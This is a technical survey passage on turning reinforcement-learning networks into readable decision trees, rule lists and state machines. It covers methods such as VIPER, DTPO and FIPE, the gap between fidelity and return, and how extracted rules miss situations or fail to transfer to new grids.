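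Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show why fidelity can be a poor guide to return. An agent starts in the middle. A side exit near the left end leads to a reward of, say, 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The best policy is to walk left and turn off at the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best one everywhere except at the exit, which it misses, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best one almost everywhere but earns 29.5. An engineer who needs a controller should choose the policy that goes right, but it would give the wrong prediction of where the original agent goes.

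Some networks produce a probability for each action instead of a Q-value. For these, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability as the Q-value. If a network pushes left with a probability of 0.99 and right with 0.01, the weight is ln(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the weight is about 0.4. This weight measures how strongly the network prefers one action over another, so it is a good substitute for the original only if the network has stronger preferences when more is at stake. The cart-pole and simplified Pong experiments both used this substitute.

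The weighting allowed much smaller trees. On the full Atari version of Pong, VIPER ran 80 rounds of 10 games and needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, whereas DAgger needed 7,967. Size mattered because proving safety takes longer for larger trees.

### From a network to a Prolog program

Garrido-Merchán turns a trained network into something closer to an expert system, a program in Prolog. In this language, programmers write facts and if-then rules, called clauses, and a separate engine applies them. His main test was a game in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door between two rooms and reach a goal on the other side. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for each step.

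The first stage records the action the network selects in every reachable state of the game, which is possible because there are only 16,944. For larger tasks, the method uses DAgger instead.

The second stage grows an ordered list of clauses. The method scores each candidate clause by multiplying its coverage (the share of the remaining states to which it applies) by its precision (the share of those in which it gives the network's action). Both figures give more weight to states that the network visits often. A clause that applies to 30 per cent of the remaining states and is right in 90 per cent of them scores 0.27, so it beats a clause that is always right but applies to only 10 per cent. The method adds the best clause to the list and repeats the search on the states that are left. The list ends with a default clause, which has no conditions and gives the most common action among the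 remaining states.

Clauses can contain variables, so "If the path to the key leads in direction D, move in direction D" replaces separate rules for up, down, left and right.

The third stage edits the list to raise its return. The method tries adding a more specific clause, reordering the clauses, or deleting one, and calculates the exact return of each new list. It keeps an edit only if the return rises by at least a set amount, regardless of how well the new list agrees with the network.

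The table gives one finished list in plain words. The program uses the first rule whose conditions hold.

| Order | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is an open path to the goal | Take a step along it |
| 2 | The agent is on the key, the door is not open, and the goal is in the other room | Pick up |
| 3 | There is a path to the key | Take a step along it |
| 4 | The agent is next to the door and has the key | Open the door |
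| 5 | There is a path to the door and the agent has the key | Take a step along it |
| 6 | The agent is not next to the door | Pick up |
| 7 | (default) | Move up |
| 8 | (default) | Move right |

Most of these rules read like sensible advice, but their order matters as much as it did in MYCIN's rules. Rule 6 seems absurd by itself because it would have the agent pick something up almost anywhere, but it applies only when the first five rules have failed. Rule 8 can never apply because rule 7 comes first and has no conditions.

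The list is short partly because much of the computation happens inside the terms it uses. Garrido-Merchán chose these terms by hand, including the "path to" condition, which searches the rooms, taking account of walls and the locked door. The method can combine the terms but cannot invent new ones. The network learned from a plain encoding of the state, so a clause containing "path to" does not show that the network computes a path.

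Garrido-Merchán tested the method on two groups of 15 networks. Rules copied from the fully trained group already achieved the best possible return, 0.812, so editing did not improve them. He stopped training the other group early. Rules copied from those networks had a typical return of about 0.60, and editing improved ten of the 15 rule lists. Fourteen of the final lists reached the best possible return, and the other reached 0.811. He describes the result as a repaired program rather than a faithful clone.

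Because the rules were readable, he could also look for faults in them directly. He gave three of the weaker lists to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and asked it to find what was wrong. Claude found that the rule for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent that stood there without the key got stuck. It proposed four edits across the three lists. All four passed the test, and all three lists reached the best possible return. The automatic search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations per list to reach that return, whereas Claude's edits needed one or two. The diagnosis resembles Davis's session with TEIRESIAS, in which an expert traced a wrong answer to a missing rule. But that expert had to judge from medical knowledge whether the new rule was right, while here the edits could be judged by the game's score.

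### Trees trained without a teacher

If people are going to run the tree itself, they may not need to train a network and copy it. Vos and Verwer (2024) train the tree directly in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Reinforcement learning usually improves a network through many slight changes to its weights. This is harder with a tree, because moving one threshold slightly may send a whole group of states down a different branch. Their method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), makes slight changes to the tree's target outputs and then builds a new tree to produce them.

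The algorithm starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates the advantage of each action taken, meaning how much better or worse it did than the policy's average in that state. It raises the target probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It then fits a new tree to these targets and keeps that tree only if it improves the training objective.

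In cart-pole, for example, the probabilities of pushing left and right both begin at 50 per cent. Suppose pushing right is better than average when the pole leans right and worse when it leans left. The new target probability for pushing right might be 60 per cent when the pole leans right and 40 per cent when it leans left, and a tree can match these targets with one comparison on the angle. Later rounds sharpen the probabilities and add comparisons. Every ten rounds, the method tests a version of the tree that always takes its most probable action, and after 1,500 rounds it returns the best of these versions. A neural network helps to estimate the advantages during training but is not part of the finished policy.

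Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting both to trees with 16 leaves, and neither was better overall. On cart-pole, DTPO averaged 494 and VIPER 367. In a game where a tiger hunts an antelope, DTPO scored 1.00 and VIPER 0.27, but in one maze of slippery ice, DTPO scored 0.42 and VIPER 0.85. The quality of VIPER's teacher explains much of this. In the tiger game, the teacher itself scored only 0.19, so VIPER might have done better with a different one. Each average came from only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

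With DTPO, the path through the tree is a true record of how the agent chose its action, as MYCIN's trace was. There is no separate network that the rules have to match. But DTPO cannot help someone who has to check a network already in use, because it produces a new agent instead of a description of the old one.

### Cutting a tree down

Extracted trees are often too large to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) prune trees copied from networks, with up to 1,024 leaves. If two neighbouring leaves give the same action, they can be merged without changing any decision. Other cuts may change what the tree does, so Ringer and Tokic run the tree again after making them.

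The main pruning method assumes that parts of the tree the agent seldom uses matter less. It counts how often the agent visits each node, removes a batch of the least visited ones and measures the new average reward. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately. It can therefore keep the few nodes that matter and remove the rest. It records every accepted edit with its measured effect, so a reader can see how the tree was reduced.

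Ringer and Tokic call the check on each cut a non-inferiority test. It sets a minimum reward for the new tree:

minimum = min(max(R − Δ, Φ), Γ).

R is the reward of the tree before the cut, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest reward allowed at any point, and Γ is the original tree's reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 500, Δ is 10 and Φ is 450, so Γ is 490. If the current tree scores 480, the next must score at least 470, and if it scores 455, the next must score at least 450. If a cut raises the score to 520, the next tree must score only 490, so a lucky result does not block later cuts. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses a different formula, under which the score could keep falling below 450 in small steps.

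Ringer and Tokic's test compares an average reward with a minimum, without allowing for chance. On one version of the lunar lander, the starting tree averaged 236.5 with a spread of 95.5, so chance could determine whether a small cut passed. In medicine, a non-inferiority trial has to account for chance before concluding that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one.

Bain and Sammut used a rougher form of the same idea when they pruned the pilots' trees, also cutting until performance suffered. Both methods can remove a branch for a rare emergency if no emergency happens during the test runs. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some seldom-used nodes are essential for a high reward, but their test can protect those nodes only if the runs include situations that need them.

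### Surrogate or replacement

The same extracted tree may work well as a replacement policy and badly as a surrogate, or the other way round. A replacement should earn a high return and need not reproduce the network's mistakes, but a surrogate should reproduce them, because they may be what the reader most needs to know about.

Li and colleagues' method, Dpic, shows how the two aims can compete. It gives each of the tree's choices a cost:

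cost = −A(s, a) + α (if the tree and the network disagree).

A(s, a) is the advantage of the tree's action, which is zero for the network's own action and negative for a worse one. The number α is a fixed penalty for choosing a different action from the network. Suppose a wrong action loses 0.01 in an ordinary state and 10 in a critical one. With α at zero, the penalty for the critical mistake is 1,000 times as large, so ordinary states have little effect on how the tree is fitted. With α at 1, the penalties are 11 and 1.01, a ratio of only about 11. A larger α makes the tree a closer copy of the network, but puts relatively less weight on the states that matter most for return.

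EXPLAIN, which Dispoto and colleagues designed to describe an expert policy, combines similar aims. Its surrogate can be a linear model, which weights each input and adds the results, so a reader can see which inputs count for or against an action. Training rewards the surrogate for choosing actions with a high advantage and for giving actions similar probabilities to the network's. In one example, a trading agent's decision to buy makes little difference on most days because the price hardly moves, so a simple model should copy the agent most carefully on the few occasions when most of the profit is at stake. Unlike DAgger and VIPER, EXPLAIN can learn from stored logs.

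| Method | Source of the rules | What it tries to achieve | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot rules (Bain and Sammut) | Logs of human flights | A short rule that can still fly the plane | Replacement |
| TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik) | A network's answers to generated cases | Agreement with the network | Surrogate |
| VIPER (Bastani and colleagues) | A network's actions and Q-values | High return from a tree small enough to verify | Replacement |
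| Dpic (Li and colleagues) | A network's actions and advantages | High return, with a penalty for disagreement | Mainly surrogate |
| EXPLAIN (Dispoto and colleagues) | Stored records of a network's behaviour | Similar actions, especially where they affect return | Surrogate |
| Prolog program (Garrido-Merchán) | A network's actions, then edits | Agreement at first, then return | Replacement |
| DTPO (Vos and Verwer) | The tree's own trial and error | Return | Replacement |
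| Pruning (Ringer and Tokic) | A tree copied from a network | Fewer leaves without much loss of return | Replacement |

Someone who used a replacement as a surrogate could miss serious faults in the network. When Garrido-Merchán stopped training early and had the networks always take their top-ranked action, the networks reached the goal in about 70 per cent of cases on average, while the edited Prolog programs reached it every time. A person reading one of those programs to learn about the network would find a sound plan for fetching the key and opening the door, but no sign of the network's failures.

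## Do the extracted rules describe what the agent does, and why?

Saying that extracted rules describe an agent can mean that following them earns the same return, leads to the same actions, or leads to those actions for the same reasons. These claims run from weakest to strongest, and the last matters most to someone who wants to predict what the agent will do in untested situations.

Two controllers can earn the same return and share a fault that the return does not measure. Bastani and colleagues found that a network and an extracted tree both earned the full 200 on cart-pole, but neither would bring the pole to rest upright, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height. To get a tree they could prove stable, they had to copy a different teacher, a standard control method designed for stability.

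### More agreement, less return

Rules that chose the network's action in every state would earn the same return as the network, but rules that nearly always agree with it can earn much less. Bastani and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.3 of their paper.

The theorem extends their corridor example to corridors of any length. In that example, the best policy is to walk left and turn off at a side exit. T is the number of steps allowed, and the corridor gets longer as T increases. The side exit gives a reward of T, and the far right end gives T − α, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The table shows the case α = 0.5.

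| Steps allowed | Policy | Disagreement with the best policy | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Always left | 1 step in 30 | 30 |
| 30 | Always right | Every step but the last | 0.5 |
| 300 | Always left | 1 step in 300 | 300 |
| 300 | Always right | Every step but the last | 0.5 |

As the corridor gets longer, the always-left policy agrees with the best policy more and more closely, yet its loss keeps growing.

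Bastani and colleagues designed the corridor to make this point, but trained agents show the same effect. One of Garrido-Merchán's rule lists for cart-pole had nine clauses and read like textbook advice to push towards the side to which the pole is tipping. It chose the same action as the network in about 90 per cent of new states. The network typically scored 489.8 out of 500, but the list scored only about 210, because its thresholds were coarse and its small errors added up.

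Lower fidelity does not always reduce performance. In a second key-and-door game, a Prolog list matched the network in 91 per cent of states, compared with about 99 per cent for two kinds of decision tree. When all three were moved to a larger grid, the list scored 0.988 and the trees 0.968 and 0.979.

### What a disagreement can cost

A plain count of disagreements treats a state the agent meets constantly like one it almost never meets. Garrido-Merchán therefore weights each state s by how often the network visits it, with early visits counting for more:

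d(s) = (1 − γ) × the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × (the probability that the network is in state s at step t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights of all the states add up to 1. The disagreement rate, ε, is the total weight of the states where the rules and the network choose different actions. If they disagree in one common state with a weight of 0.008 and in 500 rare states with a combined weight of 0.002, ε is 0.01.

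He then proves a limit on how much return the rules can lose compared with the network:

loss ≤ 2 × Rmax × ε / (1 − γ)².

Rmax is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. An agent's return must lie between −Rmax / (1 − γ) and Rmax / (1 − γ), so one wrong action can lower it by at most 2Rmax / (1 − γ). The discounted weights of the steps in a run add up to 1 / (1 − γ), and the rules disagree with the agent on a share ε of that total. Multiplying these three quantities gives the limit, 2εRmax / (1 − γ)².

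Suppose the rules agree with the network in 99 per cent of visited states, so ε is 0.01, and γ is 0.99. The limit is then 2 × Rmax × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 200Rmax. Returns can only range from −100Rmax to 100Rmax, so this limit holds for any two policies, and the guarantee is uninformative even at 99 per cent fidelity. To guarantee a loss no greater than the largest reward for one step, ε would have to be 0.00005, or one disagreement in 20,000 visited states.

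Dispoto and colleagues derive their training method from a similar guarantee, which multiplies the squared distance between the two policies by 495,000 when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is useful for deciding what to train for, but an operator could not rely on it.

The limit is so loose because it assumes that every disagreement changes the return as much as possible. For each state where the rules and the network disagree, Garrido-Merchán instead calculates how much the return would change if the agent took the network's action once and then went back to following the rules. He multiplies the absolute value of each change by the state's weight, adds up the results and divides the sum by 1 − γ. The returns of the rules and the network cannot differ by more than this final figure, which he calls an advantage-gap certificate.

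For example, suppose the rules disagree with the network in two states, each with a weight of 0.005. Taking the network's action would gain 0.002 in one and 0.1 in the other. The sum is 0.005 × 0.002 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.00051, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.051. The earlier formula would still give 200Rmax.

In the original key-and-door game, the rules copied from fully trained networks typically had an ε of 0.05. The earlier formula limited the difference in return to about 994, although the best possible return is 0.812. The certificate gave a limit of 0.073, which was exactly the actual difference. Across the 15 networks, the certificate's limit was tighter than the formula's by a median factor of about 13,700.

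That difference of 0.073 was in the rules' favour. The rules played perfectly, so every disagreement that affected the return was a mistake by the network. For the networks whose training he stopped early, editing the rules raised both the rules' return and the typical disagreement rate, which went from 29 to 32 per cent.

The certificate requires an exact model of the task and a list of every state the agent can reach. With the simplest method, computation grows with the cube of the number of states. In cart-pole the state varies continuously, so Garrido-Merchán had to estimate returns from test runs.

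The certificate also compares the rules with only one version of the network. A network that gives each action a probability can either always take the most probable action or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Garrido-Merchán's rules copy the most probable action. His figures imply that the networks he stopped early averaged a return of about 0.71 when they drew actions according to their probabilities, but only about 0.24 when they always took the most probable one. If an operator ran such a network with random draws, even perfect rules for its most probable actions would describe a much worse player than the one in use.

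### Similar rules, different agents

Comparing two agents by reading their rules can also be misleading. *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a study from September 2026, describes eight networks that learned cart-pole separately. To make their rules comparable, the study split each of the four state numbers into four ranges, giving 256 boxes, one for each combination of ranges. Each rule assigns an action to a box. An agent's rule set included a rule if the agent had taken that action in that box at least eight times during training, and on at least 70 per cent of its visits.

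The study measured overlap by dividing the number of rules two agents shared by the number of distinct rules in their combined sets. The average overlap across the 28 possible pairs of agents was 0.56, which is what two sets of 100 rules would have if they shared 72 (72 / 128). Where two agents both had a rule for a box, the rules gave the same action 99.9 per cent of the time on average. A reader would probably have concluded that the agents had learned much the same policy.

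The study then tested one pair of agents whose rule sets had an overlap of 0.58 and agreed on all 77 boxes they shared. The test used 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own runs. The two agents would have chosen the same action in 51.4 per cent of them, which is close to chance with two possible actions. A predictor that ignored the state and always named the push an agent used more often in its own runs would have scored 51.3 per cent.

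Each network pushed left and right about equally often in its own runs. But when given 5,000 of the other network's states, one network pushed in a single direction in 4,994 of them and the other did so in all 5,000. The rules may have hidden this because the boxes were so large that one box could contain states requiring different pushes. They may also have hidden it because they summarised actions drawn at random during training, whereas the test used each finished network's most probable action.

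This mismatch did hurt performance in the study's other task, swinging up a jointed arm, where the worst score was −500. A policy that combined all eight agents' rules scored −443. Rebuilding the rules from the finished networks' most probable actions raised the score to −142.

The figure of 51.4 per cent compares two agents with each other, so it does not show that either agent's rules misdescribed that agent. It comes from a single pair, one of which earned 500 on cart-pole and the other 131. The study covered two small tasks, and in the arm task the rule sets hardly overlapped (0.096). A separate measurement on cart-pole compared each agent with its own rules. In new runs, the rules covered 48 per cent of steps on average and matched the agent in 89 per cent of those steps. Rules can therefore describe an agent fairly well where they apply and still be a poor basis for deciding whether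 two agents are alike.

### Rewarding fidelity

If fidelity matters, researchers can train for it. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that methods such as VIPER pursue reward at the expense of describing the original agent. Their method, FIPE, scores the simpler model by its return minus a penalty:

penalty = η × (network's probability for the action − simpler model's probability)².

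The number η sets the weight given to fidelity. If the network attacks with probability 0.9 and the simpler model with probability 0.4, the squared difference is 0.25, so the penalty is 2.5 when η is 10.

They tested FIPE on battles in the video game StarCraft II. The table gives results for a map with three soldiers on each side and a harder one with eight. Besides decision trees, they tried a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up the most similar recorded situations and copies what the network did in them, and a support vector machine, which separates the actions with boundaries calculated from selected examples.

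| Model | Same action, 3 a side | Battles won, 3 a side | Same action, 8 a side | Battles won, 8 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE nearest-neighbour model | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

On the smaller map, FIPE's tree matched the network much more closely than VIPER's and also won more often. On the larger map, all five models had nearly the same fidelity, each mispredicting at least a fifth of the network's actions, but their win rates ranged from under 1 to almost 79 per cent. The two models that won most of their battles were not trees, and neither provides a short, readable list of if-then rules.

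Liu and colleagues concede that matching outputs do not make two systems equivalent, because the processes that produce those outputs must also match. They could not observe the network's process, so they compared its actions instead.

### State machines that lose the meaning

Research on agents with memory shows how rules can reproduce an agent's actions and still mislead readers about its reasons. A recurrent network carries a memory, in the form of a long list of numbers, from one step to the next. In 2019 Anurag Koul and colleagues published a way to turn such a network into a finite-state machine, a diagram in which each state names an action and each observation leads to a next state. The method has five steps:

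1. Run the network and record its memory and its observations at every step.
2. Train small networks to compress each record into a short code in which every entry is −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these small networks into the original so that it works through the codes, and retrain it if its performance drops.
4. Run it again and record which memory code follows which, and after what observation. Each memory code becomes a state in the diagram.
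5. Merge states wherever this leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the last step, merging states, made the machines harder to understand. It reduced one machine for the Atari game Pong from 383 states to three, but it grouped screens that looked quite different to a person into the same state, because the merging algorithm preserves actions and ignores what a situation means.

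Merging states could also make an agent look more responsive than it was. A decision point is a state where the next step depends on the observation. One machine for the game Boxing had 1,274 states and no decision points before merging. After merging, it had 19 states, all decision points. Both versions scored 100. In the merged machine, the same state recurred at different moments in the game, so the observation had to determine what came next.

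Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the large machines and shortened only the stretches without decisions. Then they removed all but one branch at each decision point and checked the score. In all seven Atari games, they could do this at every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of moves that did not depend on the screen. For example, a machine for Space Invaders went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820.

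Other researchers had made maps highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced such agents. Danesh and colleagues concluded that human intuition about these highlights can be highly misleading. For example, someone who saw the ball highlighted might reasonably have supposed that the agent was tracking it to hit it.

The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves that worked once would work again. The test shows that these agents did not need the screen to get their scores, but it cannot show what they would have done if a screen had changed. In cart-pole, which starts slightly differently each time, the same pruning left two decision points, and the machine still scored 500.

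### What queries can settle

A researcher can give a network millions of states and record its action in each. The builders of expert systems could not test their rules against experts on that scale. Michalski and Chilausky, for example, had 340 diagnosed cases. Experts also tended to justify their decisions after the fact when asked about them, whereas a network's actions don't depend on who is testing it or what result they hope for. Researchers can therefore measure the fidelity of extracted rules on any chosen set of states, while the builders of expert systems often had to argue about it.

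Queries can also test some claims about reasons. A researcher can change the pole's angle while holding the cart's velocity fixed, or the reverse, to see which one changes the network's push. *Auditability Is Not One Property* reports such a test in a separate game, where one agent sent a coded message and another had to act on it. The receiver was right 99.9 per cent of the time with the true message and 50.3 per cent with a shuffled one, so the message caused its choices.

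But a changed state may be one that could never occur, and an agent's response to it may be weak evidence of how the agent normally works. Danesh and colleagues note that critics have raised this objection to the maps of influential pixels, many of which researchers made by altering the screen.

A test can identify exactly which inputs cause an action without showing why the action is right. MYCIN could apply the tetracycline rule without any information about teeth, and a perfect copy of a policy would have the same limitation. The rule "if the pole leans right, push right" leaves out the physics that makes it work. Clancey could ask the physicians for the reasons behind MYCIN's rules, but a network has no such author. Training adjusts the network to earn a higher return, which does not require it to represent why its actions succeed. It might do so anyway, but a list of its actions would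 not reveal this.

In many of these systems, the closest thing to a reason is an estimate of value. Dispoto and colleagues argue that the advantage function contains information about why one action is better than another. It can show, for example, that buying now has a higher expected return than waiting. But the number combines how likely an outcome is with how much it matters, as MYCIN's certainty factors did for *Pseudomonas*. A trader who saw an advantage of 0.3 could not tell whether the agent expected an almost certain small gain or an unlikely large one.

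Engineers can supply the missing reasons themselves. They know the physics of cart-pole, so they could correctly explain why the rule works. But the explanation would still be one they had added, and it could hide a mistake, just as a true account of myxedema could have hidden the Digitalis Advisor's. This risk is greater in tasks that people understand less well, because a plausible explanation is harder to check.

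### Running the readable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes that people avoid the problem of fidelity by using models that are readable in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable one.

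If the readable rules are themselves the controller, they cannot misdescribe what the agent does. Engineers can also prove more about them than about a neural network. Bastani and colleagues measured how far they could change a state in Atari Pong before a controller changed its action. The measurement took under three seconds per state for their decision tree. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

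The main objection is that a readable controller may perform worse. Garrido-Merchán measured the difference on cart-pole, where the maximum score is 500 and 475 counts as solving the task.

| Controller | Typical return |
|---|---|
| Network | 489.8 |
| List of 9 clauses | About 210 |
| List of about 34 clauses | 473.3 |
| List of about 120 clauses | 479.6 |

The longest list, with 120 clauses, lost only about 2 per cent of the network's return, but few people could keep that many clauses in mind. He proves that lists like these can match a network's choices as closely as anyone likes if the thresholds are fine enough, but finer thresholds make the lists longer. When the boundary between two actions runs at a slant across the state numbers, halving the error requires thresholds twice as fine. This creates about eight times as many small regions along the boundary with four state numbers,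 and about 128 times as many with eight.

Part of the drop in score came from using an ordered list. Averaged over six levels of detail, Garrido-Merchán's lists scored 78.5 points less on cart-pole than ordinary decision trees and 76.2 less than VIPER's, and they scored lower than both in all 15 comparisons. He attributes this to lists having to repeat a comparison in each clause, whereas a tree can use one comparison for many branches. Vos and Verwer's small, directly trained trees averaged 494, though in a separate experiment, so a readable controller may lose almost no performance on this task.

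Results on harder tasks are less encouraging. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree that scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. The tree had 9,757 nodes, so it was readable only in that a person could follow any single path through it. The best tree won 24 per cent of the larger StarCraft II battles. Rudin's examples come from criminal justice and healthcare, and her case for expecting no loss of accuracy may be stronger there than in control tasks like these.

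Running the readable model would also put its users in the same position as MYCIN's users. They could see exactly which rule produced each action, but they would need other evidence to judge whether the rule was right.

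## Which situations do the extracted rules miss, and when do they go out of date?

MYCIN's users could see which rule had produced a conclusion. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that programs like MYCIN, which applied specialised knowledge to a single task, often did not specify the limits of that knowledge. Physicians refer a patient to another specialist when a case goes beyond what they know, but an expert system could do this only if someone had written a rule for it.

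Bobrow and colleagues advised builders to work out with the expert when the rules would stop applying. They also recommended routine tasks, because test cases are hard to collect for a problem that comes up once every six months. A year later, Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that a field like internal medicine was too broad to capture in rules. Rule-based programs had done better at jobs such as finding faults on telephone lines, partly because missing a fault there did less harm than misdiagnosing a seriously ill patient.

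Extracted rules also have gaps, but these are easier to study. A researcher can count the situations for which the extraction program had evidence, and can run the network on the others to see what it does.

### Where the gaps come from

An extraction program learns mostly from states that the network or its student has visited. Garrido-Merchán avoided this limit in his first key-and-door game by querying the network in every reachable state, but nobody can do that when the state varies continuously.

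Guarantees about return can have the same gap. Garrido-Merchán's limits on lost return weight each state by how often the network visits it. A rule list could therefore be wrong in every state the network never reaches and still have a calculated loss of zero. These limits are acceptable for judging return under ordinary conditions, but they don't help predict what will happen when a gust of wind tips the pole further than it has ever leaned.

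The rules still give an answer in such states. In Garrido-Merchán's lists, the answer may come from the default clause, which a reader can at least recognise. The problem is harder to see in a decision tree because every leaf has conditions that look specific. Suppose the training data contain no pole leaning more than 4 degrees, and one branch reads "if the pole leans more than 2 degrees to the right, push right". The tree will also apply that branch at 11 degrees, and the reader can't tell that the data stopped at 4.

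Designers can instead record when no rule applies. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, a policy that combined eight agents' rules logged a "blind spot" whenever no rule matched the state, and let the agents' networks decide. An early version accepted a rule only if the agent had taken the same action on at least 90 per cent of its visits to a box. This excluded so many rules that the networks made every decision in the test, as the blind-spot record showed. With an ordinary default clause, the author might have credited or blamed the rules for the result.

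Stricter standards make the accepted rules more reliable but leave more states without a rule. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) describes a method that favours accuracy, so its rules capture only part of a network's decision-making. Some rules describe when the network takes an action, and others describe when it avoids one. The method then generalises these rules and enforces them while the network runs. If the return rises, the researchers have probably found situations the network was handling badly.

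More data will not help if the rules have no term for what matters. Suppose Garrido-Merchán's game had patches of ice that his "path to" condition ignored. A network whose input included the ice might learn to go round it, but two states that differed only in the ice would satisfy the same rules. Bobrow and colleagues observed that cases at the edge of an expert system's abilities often made its builders rethink their basic categories, whereas an extraction program usually has to work with the categories it was given.

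### Counting the gaps

*Auditability Is Not One Property* also measures how much of each task its rules covered, using the boxes described earlier. Cart-pole has 256 boxes. Acrobot, the task of swinging up a jointed arm, has 4,096 because its state has six numbers instead of four.

| What the rules covered | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with a rule from at least one of the eight agents | 193 of 256 (75%) | 608 of 4,096 (15%) |
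| Boxes with a rule from a single agent, on average | about 115 (45%) | about 212 (5%) |
| Boxes with a rule from all eight agents | 38 (15%) | 2 (0.05%) |
| Steps with a rule when the combined policy ran | 98.3% | 95.7% |

The last row makes the rules look nearly complete, even for Acrobot, where 85 per cent of the boxes had no rule from any agent. Both figures are correct. The combined policy mostly follows the rules, which tends to keep it in states like those the rules came from, so it rarely reaches a box without a rule.

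Counting boxes has the opposite bias, because some boxes contain no possible state. Acrobot's six numbers include the sine and cosine of each joint's angle, and the sine and cosine of one angle cannot both be close to 1. The true coverage of possible situations in Acrobot must therefore be higher than 15 per cent, though the study does not show by how much. A box also counts as covered if the rule is right in one corner of it and wrong in another.

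Another experiment in the study shows how coverage along an agent's own path can rise while the rules get worse. In this version, the agent had to follow a rule whenever one applied during training. The table gives averages for the eight cart-pole agents in later test runs.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training steered by rules |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a rule | 48% | 76% |
| Agreement between rules and network on those steps | 89% | 68% |

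According to the author, steering appears to improve the rules in the first row only because the agents had moved into a narrower range of states. Seven of the eight agents did visit a narrower range of boxes during training, although the pattern was less consistent in the test runs. To compare coverage fairly, researchers need to choose the test states beforehand and use the same ones for every agent.

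### What complete rules would cost

Garrido-Merchán calculated how many rules it might take before none of the gaps matter. Suppose the state has d numbers and the rules divide the range of each into B intervals, which gives Bᵈ boxes. One rule can cover many boxes where the network always takes the same action. But where the boundary between two actions is slanted, the rules have to follow it box by box, and it passes through roughly B^(d−1) boxes.

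With ten steps per number, that means on the order of 10 rules for two state numbers, 1,000 for four and 100,000 for six. The exact count depends on the angle of the boundary. Garrido-Merchán checked the growth rate numerically on a slanted boundary. Doubling the number of steps multiplied the boxes on the boundary by about 2 in two dimensions, 4 in three and 7.5 in four, close to the predicted 2, 4 and 8.

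The lists he extracted grew much more slowly. As he raised the number of steps from two to 12, they went from nine clauses to about 120 on cart-pole, and from 20 to about 300 on the lunar lander, whose state has eight numbers. If the lander's lists had followed the formula, the longest would have had tens of millions of clauses. The lander's lists stayed short because they followed the boundary only roughly. Even the most detailed ones matched the network in only about 78 per cent of test states, while the lists for cart-pole and Acrobot matched it in more than 95 per cent.

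A short rule list for a task with many state variables may be short because it leaves a lot out, or because the network ignores most of its inputs or the rules' vocabulary suits the task. For example, suppose a network pushes right whenever the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is above zero. Rules that test angle and velocity separately need many thresholds to approximate that boundary, but if the vocabulary has a single term for the sum, one rule is enough.

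### The same rules on a new grid

Garrido-Merchán tested the effect of vocabulary in DoorKey, his second key-and-door game. He trained 15 networks on an 8-by-8 grid and extracted rules from each, then ran the networks and the rules on smaller and larger grids without further training.

Some of the decision trees used absolute positions, such as whether the agent was in column 5 or beyond. The other trees and the Prolog lists used relations, such as whether the agent was facing the key or which move led towards the door. The table gives typical returns and the median number of clauses or leaves.

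| Controller | 6 by 6 | 8 by 8 (training size) | 16 by 16 | Clauses or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | – |
| Prolog list, relations | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 |
| CART tree, relations | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 |
| CART tree, positions | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 |
| VIPER tree, positions | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 |

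The trees that used positions never reached the goal on a new grid. They still chose an action at every step, so their output didn't show that "column 5" now meant a different place. A reader who used these trees as surrogates for the network would have expected it to fail on the new grids, but it did well.

The trees that used relations transferred about as well as the Prolog lists, so transfer depended on the vocabulary rather than the choice between a tree and a logic program. The rules worked on new sizes partly because Garrido-Merchán, who chose the vocabulary, correctly guessed what would stay the same when the size changed.

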